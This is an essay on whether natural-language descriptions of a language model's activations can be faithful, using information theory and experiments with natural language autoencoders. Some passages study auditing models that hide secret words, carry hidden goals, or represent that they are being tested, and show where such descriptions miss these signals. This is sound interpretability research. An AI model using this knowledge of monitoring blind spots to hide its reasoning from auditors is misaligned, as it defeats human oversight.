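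Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference with encryption. An encrypted message and its plain text carry the same mutual information about the sender's plans, because unlimited computation could turn one into the other. For a reader without the key, the encrypted version has almost no usable information and the plain text has plenty, so decryption raises the usable amount. They call this a violation of the data-processing inequality, but *Data Checklist* (2024) more carefully describes processing as making existing information easier to use without creating any. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) make a similar distinction in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*. The inequality limits the available information, while the information's form and the search method affect how much of it a limited reader can extract.

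To a person, an activation is much like an encrypted message. Thousands of unlabelled numbers have next to no usable information, and a paragraph about them has some, even though the paragraph contains less in total. The same can be true of a language model, as Bazzani and Mossing showed by asking Qwen3-8B to infer three things about writers:

- the age group of bloggers, from 901 posts;
- the period between 1700 and 1920 in which authors wrote, from 996 excerpts of prose;
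- the native language of people writing in English, from 849 essays and with nine languages to choose from.

The test excluded documents that stated or directly implied the answer. Under each of 32 wordings of the request, Qwen guessed the answer once from the document and once from NLA descriptions of four to eight activations in it. It was more accurate with the descriptions for almost every wording.

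A writer's native language affects the essay, the essay determines the activations, and the NLA turns the activations into descriptions. By the data-processing inequality, the descriptions cannot contain more information about the writer than the essay does. They improved Qwen's ability to use that information. Bazzani and Mossing chose these attributes because they probably help a model predict the next word, while its training as an assistant gives it little practice in stating them. On this view, Qwen's activations encoded an inference about the writer that it could not report when asked directly.

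The gain could have other causes. The NLA produced eight descriptions of each activation, which added a lot of computation on the same document. Before its main training, the verbaliser had learned from examples written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, and it may have picked up some of the stronger model's skill at detecting such traits. Either would increase the usable information even if Qwen had not already reached the same conclusion internally.

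Claude Opus 4.8, a far more capable model, was much more accurate from the documents alone. It was noticeably worse at guessing bloggers' ages than at the other two tasks, perhaps because posts contain few clues to their author's age. Descriptions had less to add for Opus because it could already infer so much from the text. How much they help therefore depends on the reader, and the advantage Qwen gained from them may shrink or vanish for a stronger model with the same transcript.

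### Who is bound by premise 2

With the weights held fixed, a description of one activation carries no more information about a run than the activation does, and rewording the description cannot recover what it omits. Premise 2 is correct to that extent. But the conclusion of the argument from loss is that *nobody* can compare a self-description faithfully with an internal state, and this follows only if the loss affects everybody.

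Someone who has only the description cannot recover the detail it leaves out, or tell whether a sentence came from the activation or from the verbaliser's own knowledge. A developer with the weights and the transcript can regenerate the activation, use a different verbaliser, or test a sentence by some other method. The developer is limited by the effort and skill needed to extract an answer from the activation, which the data-processing inequality does not address.

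## How many words an internal state needs: rate and distortion

Premise 1 of the argument from loss is that an activation carries more information than any practical text about it. People usually support this by comparing storage sizes. For example, an estimate by Zhu and colleagues implies that writing out every digit of one vector would take about 2,700 tokens. A reader who can tolerate some error needs fewer words, and fewer still if activations vary less than their storage format allows.

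### The price of accuracy

*The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, 2026) treats the explanation of an activation as a message. A sender has the vector x and transmits a short code, from which a receiver builds an approximation x̂. The *rate* is the length of the message, and the *distortion* is the average error in x̂. Sender and receiver agree on the code beforehand, and that agreement doesn't count toward the rate. The paper applies this framework to sparse autoencoders, networks that rebuild an activation by adding up a few directions from a learned list. The framework fits an NLA equally well, with the verbaliser as sender, the reconstructor as receiver and a few paragraphs of English as the message.

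The *rate-distortion function*, which comes from Claude Shannon, gives the lowest rate that keeps the average error within a budget D:

R(D) = min I(x; x̂), over all ways of producing x̂ from x with average error ≤ D.

This limit applies to every code, whether the message consists of words, features or pixels. Codes that encode many vectors together can get arbitrarily close to it, while a code that encodes one vector at a time may need a somewhat higher rate.

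The function has a simple form for a number that follows a normal distribution with variance σ², when distortion means squared error. On the scale used for continuous quantities, the receiver's uncertainty before the message is ½ log₂(2πeσ²) bits. Afterwards the remaining error has a variance of at most D. No distribution with a given variance is more uncertain than the normal one, so at most ½ log₂(2πeD) bits of uncertainty remain. The message has to supply at least the difference:

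½ log₂(σ²/D) bits.

Each extra bit therefore cuts the squared error to a quarter. One more bit can halve the range in which the number might lie, and halving an error quarters its square.

For d independent numbers with equal variance, the costs add up. The share of the variance that remains as error, D/σ², is 1 − FVE, so the total is

R = (d/2) log₂(1/(1 − FVE)).

Real activations probably don't vary this evenly, but the formula still gives the worst case. No other source with d dimensions and the same total variance needs a larger number of bits for a given squared error. Correlations between the numbers, unequal variances and other shapes of distribution can only reduce that number.

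### A vector from Qwen2.5-7B

Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with a released NLA, has activations of 3,584 numbers and a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens. One token can carry at most log₂ 152,000, or about 17.2 bits. Text would reach that limit only if every token were equally likely at every position, which would make it gibberish. Ordinary prose is far more predictable, and a common rule of thumb is about one bit per letter, or 4 bits per token at four letters per token. This is a rough assumption, and the values in the last column of the table scale in proportion to it.

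| FVE | Bits needed in the worst case | Tokens at 17.2 bits each | Tokens at 4 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1,792 | 104 | 448 |
| 0.75 | 3,584 | 208 | 896 |
| 0.80 | 4,161 | 242 | 1,040 |
| 0.90 | 5,953 | 346 | 1,488 |
| 0.99 | 11,906 | 692 | 2,976 |

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues limit their NLAs' descriptions to fewer than 500 tokens. At 4 bits per token, 500 tokens carry 2,000 bits, which in the worst case gives an FVE of about 0.54. Even this estimate is too high, because the verbaliser picks its words partly at random. A random choice between "quickly" and "rapidly" adds entropy to the text but no information about the activation.

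Released NLAs do much better than 0.54. Hugging Face's model page for the Qwen2.5-7B verbaliser, *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av*, gives an FVE of 0.752 on the training data, and *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.75 to 0.80 for the released NLAs. The descriptions may carry more than 4 bits per token, activations may be easier to describe than the worst case, or both. The first explanation alone would require about 7.2 bits per token, which is high for prose but conceivable in text full of names and quotations. The FVE alone cannot show which explanation is right.

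### Where the variation lies

Activations would take fewer bits to describe than in the worst case if they varied much more in some directions than in others, or if their numbers depended on one another in ways that a good code could exploit. When the directions are independent and normally distributed but have unequal variances, the shortest code follows a rule called *reverse water-filling*. The rule sets a single error level for all directions, like a water level, so that the errors add up to the permitted total. If a direction's variance is below that level, the code spends no bits on it, and all its variation becomes error. If the variance is above the level, the code uses enough bits to reduce the error to that level.

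Suppose an activation has four directions with variances of 16, 2, 1 and 1, and the target is an FVE of 0.8. The total variance is 20, so the permitted error is 4, which puts the water level at 1. The direction with variance 16 gets ½ log₂ 16 = 2 bits, the one with variance 2 gets half a bit, and the others get none, for a total of 2.5 bits. If the same variance were spread equally across the four directions, the total would be 4.6 bits.

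The Gaussian formula also gives a rough limit on how evenly Qwen2.5-7B's activations can vary. If the variation is normally distributed and spread equally over some number of independent directions, an FVE of 0.75 requires one bit per direction. So if a description carries no more than 2,000 bits, there can be no more than 2,000 such directions.

Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, arrived at much smaller numbers from geometry. He estimated the *intrinsic dimension* of the activations in six models with 124 million to 1.5 billion weights. This is the number of coordinates needed to specify a position among the activations that actually occur, as two coordinates specify a position on a globe even though the globe sits in three-dimensional space. The estimates were 1% to 3% of the number of entries in the vector, which would be 36 to 108 dimensions for a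 vector of 3,584 numbers. If 108 dimensions were equally variable and independent, an FVE of 0.75 would require 108 bits, or about 27 tokens of prose. This is only a rough indication for Qwen, because the models were small and a curved surface can extend in many more directions than it has dimensions.

Experiments on length also suggest that NLA descriptions are longer than they need to be. *NLA explanations can be shortened without harming* describes several NLAs for Qwen3-8B trained with a penalty for each token they wrote. With a small penalty, descriptions became 28% shorter and FVE rose by 0.007. Doubling the penalty made them about 40% shorter but lowered FVE by 0.015. Some of the shortening came from terser wording, and it isn't clear how much came from dropping content. With the heaviest penalty, the descriptions were mostly a few words that repeated the end of the input. The reconstructor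 was fixed in these runs, but repeating two of them with a reconstructor that was also trained gave similar results.

### The container and its contents

At 16 bits per number, storing an activation from Qwen2.5-7B takes 57,344 bits. This is the size of the container. What it contains, for someone who knows the model, cannot exceed the information in the text that the model has read so far, because the text determines the activation:

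H(activation | weights) ≤ H(text | weights).

A hundred tokens of ordinary prose carry about 400 bits, so an activation computed from them has at most about 400 bits of content, or 0.7% of its storage size. Filling that storage would take more than 3,300 tokens of gibberish or 14,000 tokens of prose.

Because different prompts almost surely produce different last-position vectors, as Nikolaou and colleagues proved, this upper limit is also close to the actual content, if we count differences of any size. Their proof of this property, called *injectivity*, has four steps:

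1. The last-position vector is an extremely smooth function of the model's weights. The technical term is real-analytic, which means that a power series describes the function around every point.
2. For any two different prompts, the squared distance between their vectors is also real-analytic in the weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights so thin that a random draw has no chance of landing on it.
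3. It is not zero everywhere, because they can construct weights that separate the two prompts. If the prompts differ at an early token, for example, an attention head can copy that token's identity to the last position.
4. A step of ordinary training is a smooth transformation of the weights that cannot squeeze a spread-out distribution of weights onto such a thin set. A model that starts from random weights therefore stays injective after any finite number of steps.

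Somebody could still build an exception by hand, for instance by giving two vocabulary items the same initial vector. Rounding also creates exceptions. For prompts of more than about 3,334 arbitrary tokens, there are more possible prompts than 57,344-bit vectors, so some prompts must share a stored vector, though nearly all of these prompts would be gibberish.

*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) takes a stricter view of invertibility. Many of a transformer's components map different vectors to the same output, so arbitrary input vectors may not be recoverable from the model's output. Language models are invertible only when their inputs are restricted, for example to real sequences of tokens. This is compatible with the theorem, which covers only prompts made of tokens.

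For anyone with the weights, then, the text the model read is usually a lossless description of the activation. That description is short if the text was a short question, but it isn't the kind people want, because it gives the model's input and leaves the reader to work out what the model did with it. Fraser-Taliante and colleagues trained their NLAs on activations from contexts longer than the descriptions could be, so that the descriptions couldn't copy the whole context, though they still quote parts of it.

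Injectivity also concerns differences far smaller than an NLA could preserve. Nikolaou and colleagues counted two vectors as the same only if they were within one millionth of each other, and all the distances they measured were much greater than this. By contrast, an FVE of 0.75 leaves a typical error half as large as an activation's typical distance from the mean. A detail that shifts the activation only slightly can be lost in an error of that size.

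de Andrade, Harell and Bajić (2026), in *Understanding Rate-Distortion Performance in Distributed Transformer Inference*, measured how far activations compress in practice. They split a model between two devices, which meant sending the activations from one to the other, and trained networks to compress them. Their method first sends a small summary, then uses it to predict the likely range of every number in the vector, so that predictable numbers cost few bits. Some versions compressed the activations by two orders of magnitude without harming the model's *perplexity*, a measure of how badly it predicts text. Shrinking a 57,344-bit vector a hundredfold would leave about 570 bits, or roughly 140 tokens of prose.

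Even those rates probably overstate how much information the activations contain. Activations from deeper layers were harder to compress, although each layer computes its output from the one before and so cannot add information about the input. de Andrade and colleagues explain this with the theory of usable information. A compression network can save only as many bits as it can predict, and deeper layers have more complicated patterns. They conclude that the rates such networks achieve are often orders of magnitude above the true entropy.

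### One token or many

Mabrok offers a more mathematical argument that language is too coarse for internal states. He models the activations at one layer as points on a smooth k-dimensional surface, called a *manifold*. Each token has a region of the surface where it is the model's top prediction. Near the border between two regions, the two best tokens have almost the same score. Mabrok defines the *expressibility gap* as the share of the surface where these scores differ by less than some threshold, so that no single token is a confident choice. For small thresholds, the gap should grow in proportion to the threshold, and measurements on six models fit this closely.

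He then proves a bound on distortion. Replace every state with the point that represents its nearest token, and let D be the average squared distance between the two. With N tokens in the vocabulary,

D ≥ c × (volume/N)^(2/k),

where "volume" is the size of the surface and c depends on k and on how evenly the states cover the surface. The exponent is what makes this look so bad for language. On a surface with 50 dimensions, doubling the vocabulary lowers the bound by less than 3%. Halving it takes a vocabulary 2²⁵ times larger, a factor of about 33 million, which would turn 152,000 tokens into 5 trillion. Mabrok concludes that language is a coarse version of a richer structure, and that no finite vocabulary can remove the distortion.

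This is a sound description of what happens when a model has to express a state in a single token. But a description of an activation is a sequence of tokens, and n tokens can form Nⁿ different messages. Treating each message as one item in a huge vocabulary gives

D ≥ c × (volume/Nⁿ)^(2/k).

Multiplying the number of messages by 2²⁵ takes 25 more bits, which is about 1.5 extra tokens at 17.2 bits per token, or about six at 4 bits per token. The Gaussian formula gives the same number of bits, since with 50 dimensions each halving of the squared error takes 50/2 = 25 bits. A sentence therefore needs only a few more tokens to achieve what would require a vocabulary 2²⁵ times larger with single tokens. Sequences can also bring the distortion arbitrarily close to zero if their length is unlimited.

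A code that used its tokens this efficiently would be unreadable, because every available sequence would have to stand for a particular spot on the surface, and most of those sequences are nonsense as English. Requiring readable text rules out most codes, so the number of bits needed for a given accuracy can only stay the same or rise. Mencattini and colleagues prove a similar result for sparse autoencoders. Requiring each learned direction to stand for a single concept never lowers the best achievable rate at a given distortion, and often raises it. NLAs show signs of the same tradeoff between readability and accuracy. In early experiments that skipped the initial training on readable summaries, some descriptions degenerated into garbled text while FVE rose.

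### Which errors count

All these bit counts depend on how we measure the error. *Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of MP3 files, which discard frequencies people typically cannot hear, and JPEG files, which drop subtle colour variations the eye hardly notices. An MP3 might be a poor copy of a recording when measured by the difference between waveforms, but it can still sound the same to a listener. FVE weights all squared error equally, wherever in the vector it occurs. In their compression experiments, de Andrade and colleagues instead judged the result by what the rest of the model could still predict. The same vector can need very different numbers of bits under these two measures.

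Conklin and colleagues tracked OLMo2, an open model with 7 billion weights, through its training. They found that its activations first gained information, then slowly lost whatever in the input did not help to predict the text that followed. This loss is compatible with injectivity because their method estimates information by comparing the direction of each vector with a set of random reference directions, which blurs small differences. The distinctions between prompts can all survive in the exact numbers while many of them become too small for this coarse measure to detect.

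Squared error can also give no credit for a useful piece of information. Lek and colleagues illustrate this with an activation that is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. A description that says "horizontal" rules out two of the four possibilities, so it carries 1 bit. For vectors of length 1, when the reconstructor must also answer with a vector of length 1, the lowest average squared error it can reach is

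2 − 2‖μ‖,

where ‖μ‖ is the length of the average of the remaining candidates. Left and right cancel out, so their average is zero and the error is 2. The average of all four directions is also zero, so the error was 2 before the reconstructor received any description. The word "horizontal" is true and halves the possibilities, yet it does nothing for FVE.

More often, a fact matters to a reader but accounts for very little of the variation. Suppose that one direction in an activation indicates whether the model represents its situation as a test, and accounts for 0.1% of the total variance. Leaving it out of a description lowers FVE by only 0.001. Reverse water-filling gives it no bits if its variance is below the water level, even if the rest of the message is hundreds of words long. *NLA explanations can be shortened without harming* raises this possibility for a model's awareness of being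 tested, and contrasts it with the final token of the input, which is very useful for reconstruction but of no interest to a reader who already has the text.

Bazzani and Mossing found a pattern that fits this concern when they had NLAs describe activations from Qwen3-8B just before it answered a mathematics problem without written working. Early in training, the descriptions got better at mentioning a plausible solution method. Later they got worse at this and at identifying when a book was written, although reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that information useful for rebuilding the vector was displacing information useful to an auditor.

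### Facts that need only one bit

Many questions people ask about a model have short answers. Whether a misleading hint caused a wrong answer is a yes-or-no question, so the answer carries at most 1 bit, and only about 0.47 bits if hints cause one wrong answer in ten. Any description is long enough to include that, so length can't be the reason when NLAs fail to provide it. The verbaliser may have written about something else, or the activation may not contain the answer. Bazzani and Mossing consider the second explanation plausible for hints, because the question is partly about what the model would have done without the hint.

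A study of written memory more clearly separates a lack of space from a poor choice of what to keep. Guo and Guo (2026), in *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering*, gave language models logs of events that granted or withdrew a service's permission to use a resource, then asked whether a particular service could act now. The answer depends on a small set of current facts, however long the log is. They had Qwen2.5-14B keep a running summary of at most 256 tokens, which can hold up to about 4,400 bits, far more than the facts required. After 256 events, its answers were no better than chance. The summaries used only 171 of the 256 tokens, and just 8 out of 80 mentioned the service and resource being asked about. The model had dropped entries that seemed inactive, and they never reappeared. A larger limit would not have helped, because the summaries had space for what they left out.

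Premise 1 is false in general. For a known model, the text read so far contains all the information in the activation, and that text is often short enough to read. The premise is almost certainly true of NLA descriptions, which are shorter than many of the contexts behind the activations and leave a fifth or more of the variance unexplained. But the usual comparison of storage sizes exaggerates the loss, by a factor of more than a hundred when the model has read only a paragraph. The argument from loss also requires that the missing information include what the reader wants to know, and counting bits cannot establish this. A yes-or-no fact fits in one sentence, but a description with an FVE of 0.99 can still omit it.

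## What it means for a text to be similar to an internal state

Premise 3 of the argument from loss is that a faithful comparison between a text and an activation requires the detail that the text omits. Only some comparisons require that detail, so whether the premise is true depends on what "similar" and "faithful" mean.

### Similar in what respect?

The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in "Seven Strictures on Similarity" that calling two things similar is empty unless one says in what respect. Any two things share some properties but not all. Counting the shared properties doesn't help either. If belonging to any group counts as a property, and the world contains only an activation, a sentence and a lottery ticket, then each pair shares exactly two properties, which are belonging to the group of just those two and belonging to the group of all three. By this count, the lottery ticket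 is as similar to the activation as the sentence is. In a world with more things, the count is higher but still the same for every pair.

Somebody has to decide which properties matter before we can say that some things are more similar than others. Goodman gives the example of luggage at an airport, where the pilot cares about a bag's weight and its owner cares about its destination. He adds that once we name the property, the word "similar" adds nothing, since two bags that are similar in weighing 20 kilograms just both weigh 20 kilograms.

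### Truth without resemblance

A more basic objection to looking for similarity between a sentence and a vector is that descriptions don't work by resembling things. A forecast can describe rain without resembling it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* (2016) sets out the standard reasons. Resemblance runs in both directions, but "the model is planning a rhyme" can describe an activation without the activation describing the sentence. Resemblance also makes it hard to explain mistakes. A false description is still about its target, but on the simplest resemblance theory, a description that was different enough from the activation would not be about it.

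A sentence is faithful to an internal state when it is true of that state. For Šekrst and Geld, an explanation is faithful when it correctly describes the role a state plays in producing the output.

Denamganaï puts this into mathematical form. Let ℋ be the set of possible activations and 𝒜 the set of possible accounts. The *truth relation* R is the set of all pairs (h, c) in which the account c is true of the activation h. It gives two further sets:

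A(h) = all the accounts that are true of h

E(c) = all the activations that c is true of.

Both sets usually have many members. "The user asks about trademark law", "the user asks about law" and "the user does not want a recipe" can all be true of one activation. "The user asks about law" is also true of many other activations. Anything that a true account implies is also true, so A(h) always includes vacuous accounts such as "the model is processing text".

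Denamganaï uses a relation instead of assigning each account a probability. Probabilities would make it harder to distinguish cases where several accounts are true from cases where only one is true and nobody knows which.

He also separates how much an edit changes an account's wording from how much it changes the account's truth. Changing "trademark" to "copyright" replaces only one word but makes the account false. If we judged by wording, that version would still be a better match than a paraphrase that replaces nearly every word and keeps every fact.

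### Four ways to compare them

Suppose a model's explanation for an answer is that it recalled a law. One way to check this against the model's internal state is to have an activation reader describe the state, and then compare the two texts. The comparison misses anything the reader's description leaves out, and judging whether two texts agree can be unreliable. Denamganaï used a network that estimates whether one sentence implies another. It gave a 97.6% probability that an account of a "reality-shifting" adventure implied one of a "time-traveling" adventure, though it judged the same change correctly when he cut both sentences down to the clause that differed. He also used Qwen2.5-7B to judge which of two accounts fitted a conversation better. When both were true, it picked the same account in both orders of presentation only 28% of the time.

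Another way is to turn the text into a vector, for example with an NLA's reconstructor, and measure the angle between this vector and the activation. The usual measure is the cosine,

cos(a, b) = a · b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. It ignores their lengths and gives most weight to their largest components. Take an activation of just two numbers, (10, 1), where the 10 stands for a legal topic and the 1 for trademarks as opposed to copyright, which would be −1. The false account "a question about copyright law" becomes (10, −1), and its cosine with the activation is 0.98. The true account "trademarks, not copyright" might become (0, 1), with a cosine of only 0.10.

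Real cosines have a similar weakness. Denamganaï gave several automated judges a true account of a conversation and up to eight false ones, and scored their rankings on a scale from 0% for uninformed to 100% for perfect. When the false accounts described other conversations, judges for Qwen2.5-7B scored 58% to 74%, whether they read the NLA's description or used the reconstructor to compare the accounts with the activation. When the false accounts were copies of the true one with one or two claims changed, judges that used cosines scored about 18%. For Gemma 3 12B, another open model, they scored at most 28%. After he reworded the true account, they did not do significantly better than uninformed ranking for either model. The cosine identified the right conversation well, but much of its small success at identifying the right facts depended on shared wording.

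A third way is *representational similarity analysis*, which compares patterns of differences across a set of items, such as a hundred conversations, rather than a single sentence with a single vector. It measures how different each pair of activations is and, separately, how different each pair of texts is. It then uses a rank correlation to measure how similarly the two lists of differences are ordered. *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) uses this method to compare people's ratings of words with those of language models.

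*Centred kernel alignment* (CKA), which *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) introduced for comparing neural networks, works on tables of pairwise similarities. After adjusting both tables to remove the effect of the averages, it takes the cosine between them:

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²),

where Kᵢⱼ is the adjusted similarity between activations i and j, and Lᵢⱼ is the same for the texts. The score runs from 0 to 1. As *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) explains, rotating all the vectors or multiplying them by a constant leaves it unchanged. The two sets must contain the same items but can have different numbers of dimensions, according to *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024).

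Things that take very different forms can share a pattern of this kind. *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* (2025) collected people's judgements of how similar photographs were to one another and how similar their captions were to one another. The two sets of judgements had a common structure, even though a photograph does not look like its caption. However, a score for such a pattern applies only to the items used to compute it. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) points out that a CKA score from a limited sample generally guarantees nothing about items outside that sample.

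The last way to compare a text with an internal state is by what each implies about the model's behaviour. Šekrst and Geld describe an experiment in which Claude Haiku 3.5 had to name the capital of the US state that contains Dallas. Researchers found an internal feature for Texas and replaced it with one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". The claim that the model gets from Dallas to Austin by way of Texas predicts this result. A description that only mentioned Texas would identify the internal state correctly but wouldn't predict how changing it affects the answer.

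Different accounts of an internal state can still predict the same result. When researchers edited an NLA's description to say that even numbers are penalized rather than rewarded, and altered the activation to match, the model's choices changed. This is consistent with the model having a belief about the reward, but Šekrst and Geld note that it is also consistent with the model representing the instructions or being disposed towards a particular output.

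### Four states and two sentences

A small example shows how loss affects these comparisons. Suppose that a model can be in one of four states, which we can place along a line:

| State | Position | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Trademark question | 0 | "a legal question" |
| Copyright question | 1 | "a legal question" |
| Bread recipe | 10 | "a recipe" |
| Cake recipe | 11 | "a recipe" |

Every description is true, so the loss has not made any of them unfaithful. The descriptions also preserve the overall pattern. If identical sentences have a distance of 0 and different ones a distance of 1, representational similarity analysis gives a correlation of 0.85 and CKA gives 0.99. Both scores are high because the gap between law and baking accounts for nearly all the variation. A reader could not tell from them that the text does not distinguish a trademark question from a copyright question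 at all.

The two scores also would not measure whether the sentences are true. If the reader always swapped "a legal question" and "a recipe", every description would be false, but the distances between descriptions would stay the same, so both scores would too.

The text is worse than the internal state for predicting the model's behaviour only when that behaviour depends on the difference the text leaves out. For example, the text is as good as the state for predicting whether the model will mention an oven, but worse for predicting whether it will explain how to register a brand name.

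### Real differences can vanish, and false ones can appear

Auditors often want to compare groups of states, such as those a model has during tests and those it has in ordinary use. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* measures how far apart two probability distributions P and Q are:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ (P(x)/Q(x)).

It is the average number of bits of evidence against Q that one observation from P provides. Suppose that one group of prompts puts the model in the trademark state 90% of the time and the copyright state 10% of the time, and that another group does the reverse. The divergence between the states is

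0.9 log₂ 9 + 0.1 log₂ (1/9) = 2.5 bits.

In both groups, however, every description is "a legal question", so the divergence between the texts is zero.

Processing can never increase the divergence. Write P_X and Q_X for the distributions of states in the two groups, and P_Z and Q_Z for the distributions of texts. We can count the divergence between pairs of state and text in either order, as with the chain rule for mutual information. The same reader describes both groups, so the text adds no divergence once we know the state. This gives

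D(P_X‖Q_X) = D(P_Z‖Q_Z) + the average of D(P_X|Z‖Q_X|Z),

where the last term is the difference between the groups' states that remains after reading the text. Since it cannot be negative, the texts are at most as far apart as the states.

So finding a difference in the text is stronger evidence about the activations than finding none. If a reader that receives only activations writes differently about the two groups, the groups' activations must differ, but they may still be very different even if it writes the same things about both.

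The same measure also gives an exact version of the point about behaviour. If B is some behaviour, the average divergence between the prediction from the state and the best prediction from the text is I(B; X | Z), the loss term from the data-processing inequality. This term measures only the missing detail that would help predict B. In the oven example it is zero, no matter how much else the text leaves out.

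All of this concerns how often a reader writes each text, which cannot be estimated well from a single text. A reader chooses its words partly at random, so two descriptions of the same activation can differ. Suppose that a reader mentions a test in 20% of its descriptions of both groups. If an auditor reads one description from each group, exactly one of them will mention a test 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of the time, even though the rates are the same. More samples can fix this problem, but they cannot reveal a difference that the reader never expresses.

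### Picking one state out of a million

Information loss matters most when the task is to identify the exact state a text came from. Suppose there are M equally likely states, and someone reads the text Z and guesses the state X. *Fano's inequality* limits how often the guess can be right.

After reading the text, the guesser still has H(X | Z) bits of uncertainty. This uncertainty covers two questions. Whether the guess is right accounts for at most 1 bit. If it is wrong, which happens with probability Pₑ, finding the right state takes at most log₂ M more bits. So

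H(X | Z) ≤ 1 + Pₑ log₂ M,

and therefore

Pₑ ≥ (H(X | Z) − 1) / log₂ M.

Identifying one state out of a million takes 19.93 bits. If the text carries 10 bits about the state's identity, 9.93 remain, and

Pₑ ≥ 8.93 / 19.93 = 0.45.

If a text carries 10 bits of information about which of a million equally likely internal states a model is in, even the best method of guessing the state from the text will be wrong at least 45% of the time. The error rate gets close to 45% only with an unusual kind of text, which names the exact state about 55% of the time and a random wrong state otherwise. A more typical 10-bit text would narrow the million states down to about 977 that fit equally well, and a guess among them would be wrong 99.9% of the time.

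But those 977 states may all have the property that a reader cares about. For example, "The user asks about trademark law" can be true of every one of them. In that case, failing to find the original activation is not evidence that the description is unfaithful.

### Analogies and differences between activations

In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (October 2026), Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues tested how much of the structure among activations gets into actual NLA descriptions. They used the released NLAs for four open models with 7 to 70 billion weights.

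They began with word analogies, such as "man is to king as woman is to queen". They added the activations for "king" and "woman" and subtracted the one for "man". If the NLA's descriptions follow this arithmetic, a description of the resulting vector should mention a queen. They tested 30,176 analogies, with four descriptions of each vector. When the activations came from the words themselves, 80% to 87% of the descriptions contained the target word, depending on the model. The subtracted word almost never appeared, while one of the added words appeared in 27% to 34% of descriptions and the other in 45% to 78%.

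An NLA could get some of these analogies right by association, since "Baghdad" might suggest "Iraq" without any arithmetic. So Blasi Núñez and colleagues looked separately at analogies where descriptions of the third word alone never mentioned the target. Descriptions of the combined vector still mentioned it 77% to 82% of the time.

The result depended heavily on which token the vectors came from. Between 54% and 93% of descriptions named the target when the vectors came from the marker that opens the assistant's turn, shortly after the word. Fewer than 2% did for any model when the vectors came from the next token. The test also used isolated words, so it provides little evidence about relations between more complicated states. Still, descriptions that leave out a large part of the variance can preserve a relation between activations that the NLA was never trained to describe.

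The second set of tests looked at differences between models. Like Bazzani and Mossing, Blasi Núñez and colleagues used models that were keeping a word secret, with 20 altered versions of each original. They ran the original and an altered version on the same neutral prompt, subtracted one activation from the other, and had the NLA describe the difference.

Subtracting first matters because the NLA might write much the same about both activations if it described them separately, as the reader in the toy example does with trademarks and copyright. Subtraction removes whatever the activations have in common. The NLA's input is also rescaled to a standard length, so a small difference is as long as a large one by the time the NLA describes it.

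The NLA named the secret word at some token position for most of the altered versions. It did best at positions before the user's prompt, where the activations are the same whatever the user asks. At positions within the prompt, it usually named the word less than 30% of the time, even with four attempts per position. Some successes were also weak evidence, such as naming "book" for the version of Qwen2.5-7B that was hiding it, because that model's NLA also mentioned "book" for 40% of the differences from versions hiding other words.

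Descriptions were less useful for broader changes. Three versions of Qwen had been trained on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or extreme sports, which can make a model misbehave well beyond those subjects. An AI agent tried to work out from the descriptions what the training had done, and was graded on a scale of 1 to 5. It averaged 2.67 with the NLA, 3.18 with an activation oracle and 3.55 with a method that combines several simpler tools. An agent that could only question the models averaged 1.80. NLA descriptions usually opened with a genre, such as a blog-style article, and mentioned the subject of the training only in passing. The agent tended to treat the genre as the main finding.

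Some of this loss comes from the NLA's training rather than from any limit on what words can convey. Blasi Núñez and colleagues trained two of the NLAs further on activation differences, with a bonus for naming the right word. On secret words that were not in this training, the Qwen NLA's success rate rose from 9.2% to 35.8%, while the Gemma 3 12B NLA's rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%.

### Which comparisons need the missing detail

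Whether missing detail matters depends on the question:

| Question | Does the answer depend on detail the text left out? |
|---|---|
| Which of a million states produced this text? | Yes |
| Are these two states the same? | Yes |
| Do the texts group the states as the activations do? | For fine distinctions, but not for broad groups |
| Will the model behave in a certain way? | Only if the behaviour depends on that detail |
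| Is this sentence true of the state? | Usually not |

The last answer has an important exception. We can check "the model is using the hint" by examining only the part of the computation that involves the hint, but to check "the model is using nothing but the hint", we have to rule out everything else, including whatever the description omits. The same is true of claims that something was the only reason or that a model has no hidden goal, which are often the claims that matter most for safety.

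Premise 3 is therefore true of claims about identity, completeness and absence, but false of ordinary claims that something is present. To check an ordinary claim, an auditor needs only the part of the state that the claim is about. Premise 4 concerns the difficulty of finding that part among thousands of unlabelled numbers.

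## What rebuilding an activation from words proves

Premise 4 of the argument from loss is that no available check shows which parts of an activation survived in a text about it. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) look like a counterexample, because an NLA turns its own description of an activation back into a vector, and software can measure how close that vector comes to the original. A high score proves that the description carries information about the activation, but not that the description's claims are true. In one experiment, an NLA scored well although almost none of its claims were true.

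### How an NLA learns to describe activations

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues make both halves of an NLA from copies of the model under study. The verbaliser is a full copy that is prompted to describe a vector. The prompt contains a placeholder token, and the activation replaces that token's usual vector. The verbaliser then writes its description as four or five short passages. The reconstructor is a copy that stops at the layer the activation came from. It receives only the description, and a learned matrix and offset turn its final vector into an estimate of the original activation.

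The loss is the average squared distance between an activation h and the rebuilt version ĥ, with activations scaled to length 1. The fraction of variance explained compares this loss with the error from always guessing the average activation, h̄:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²).

If guessing the average gives an error of 0.4 and the NLA's error is 0.1, the FVE is 0.75.

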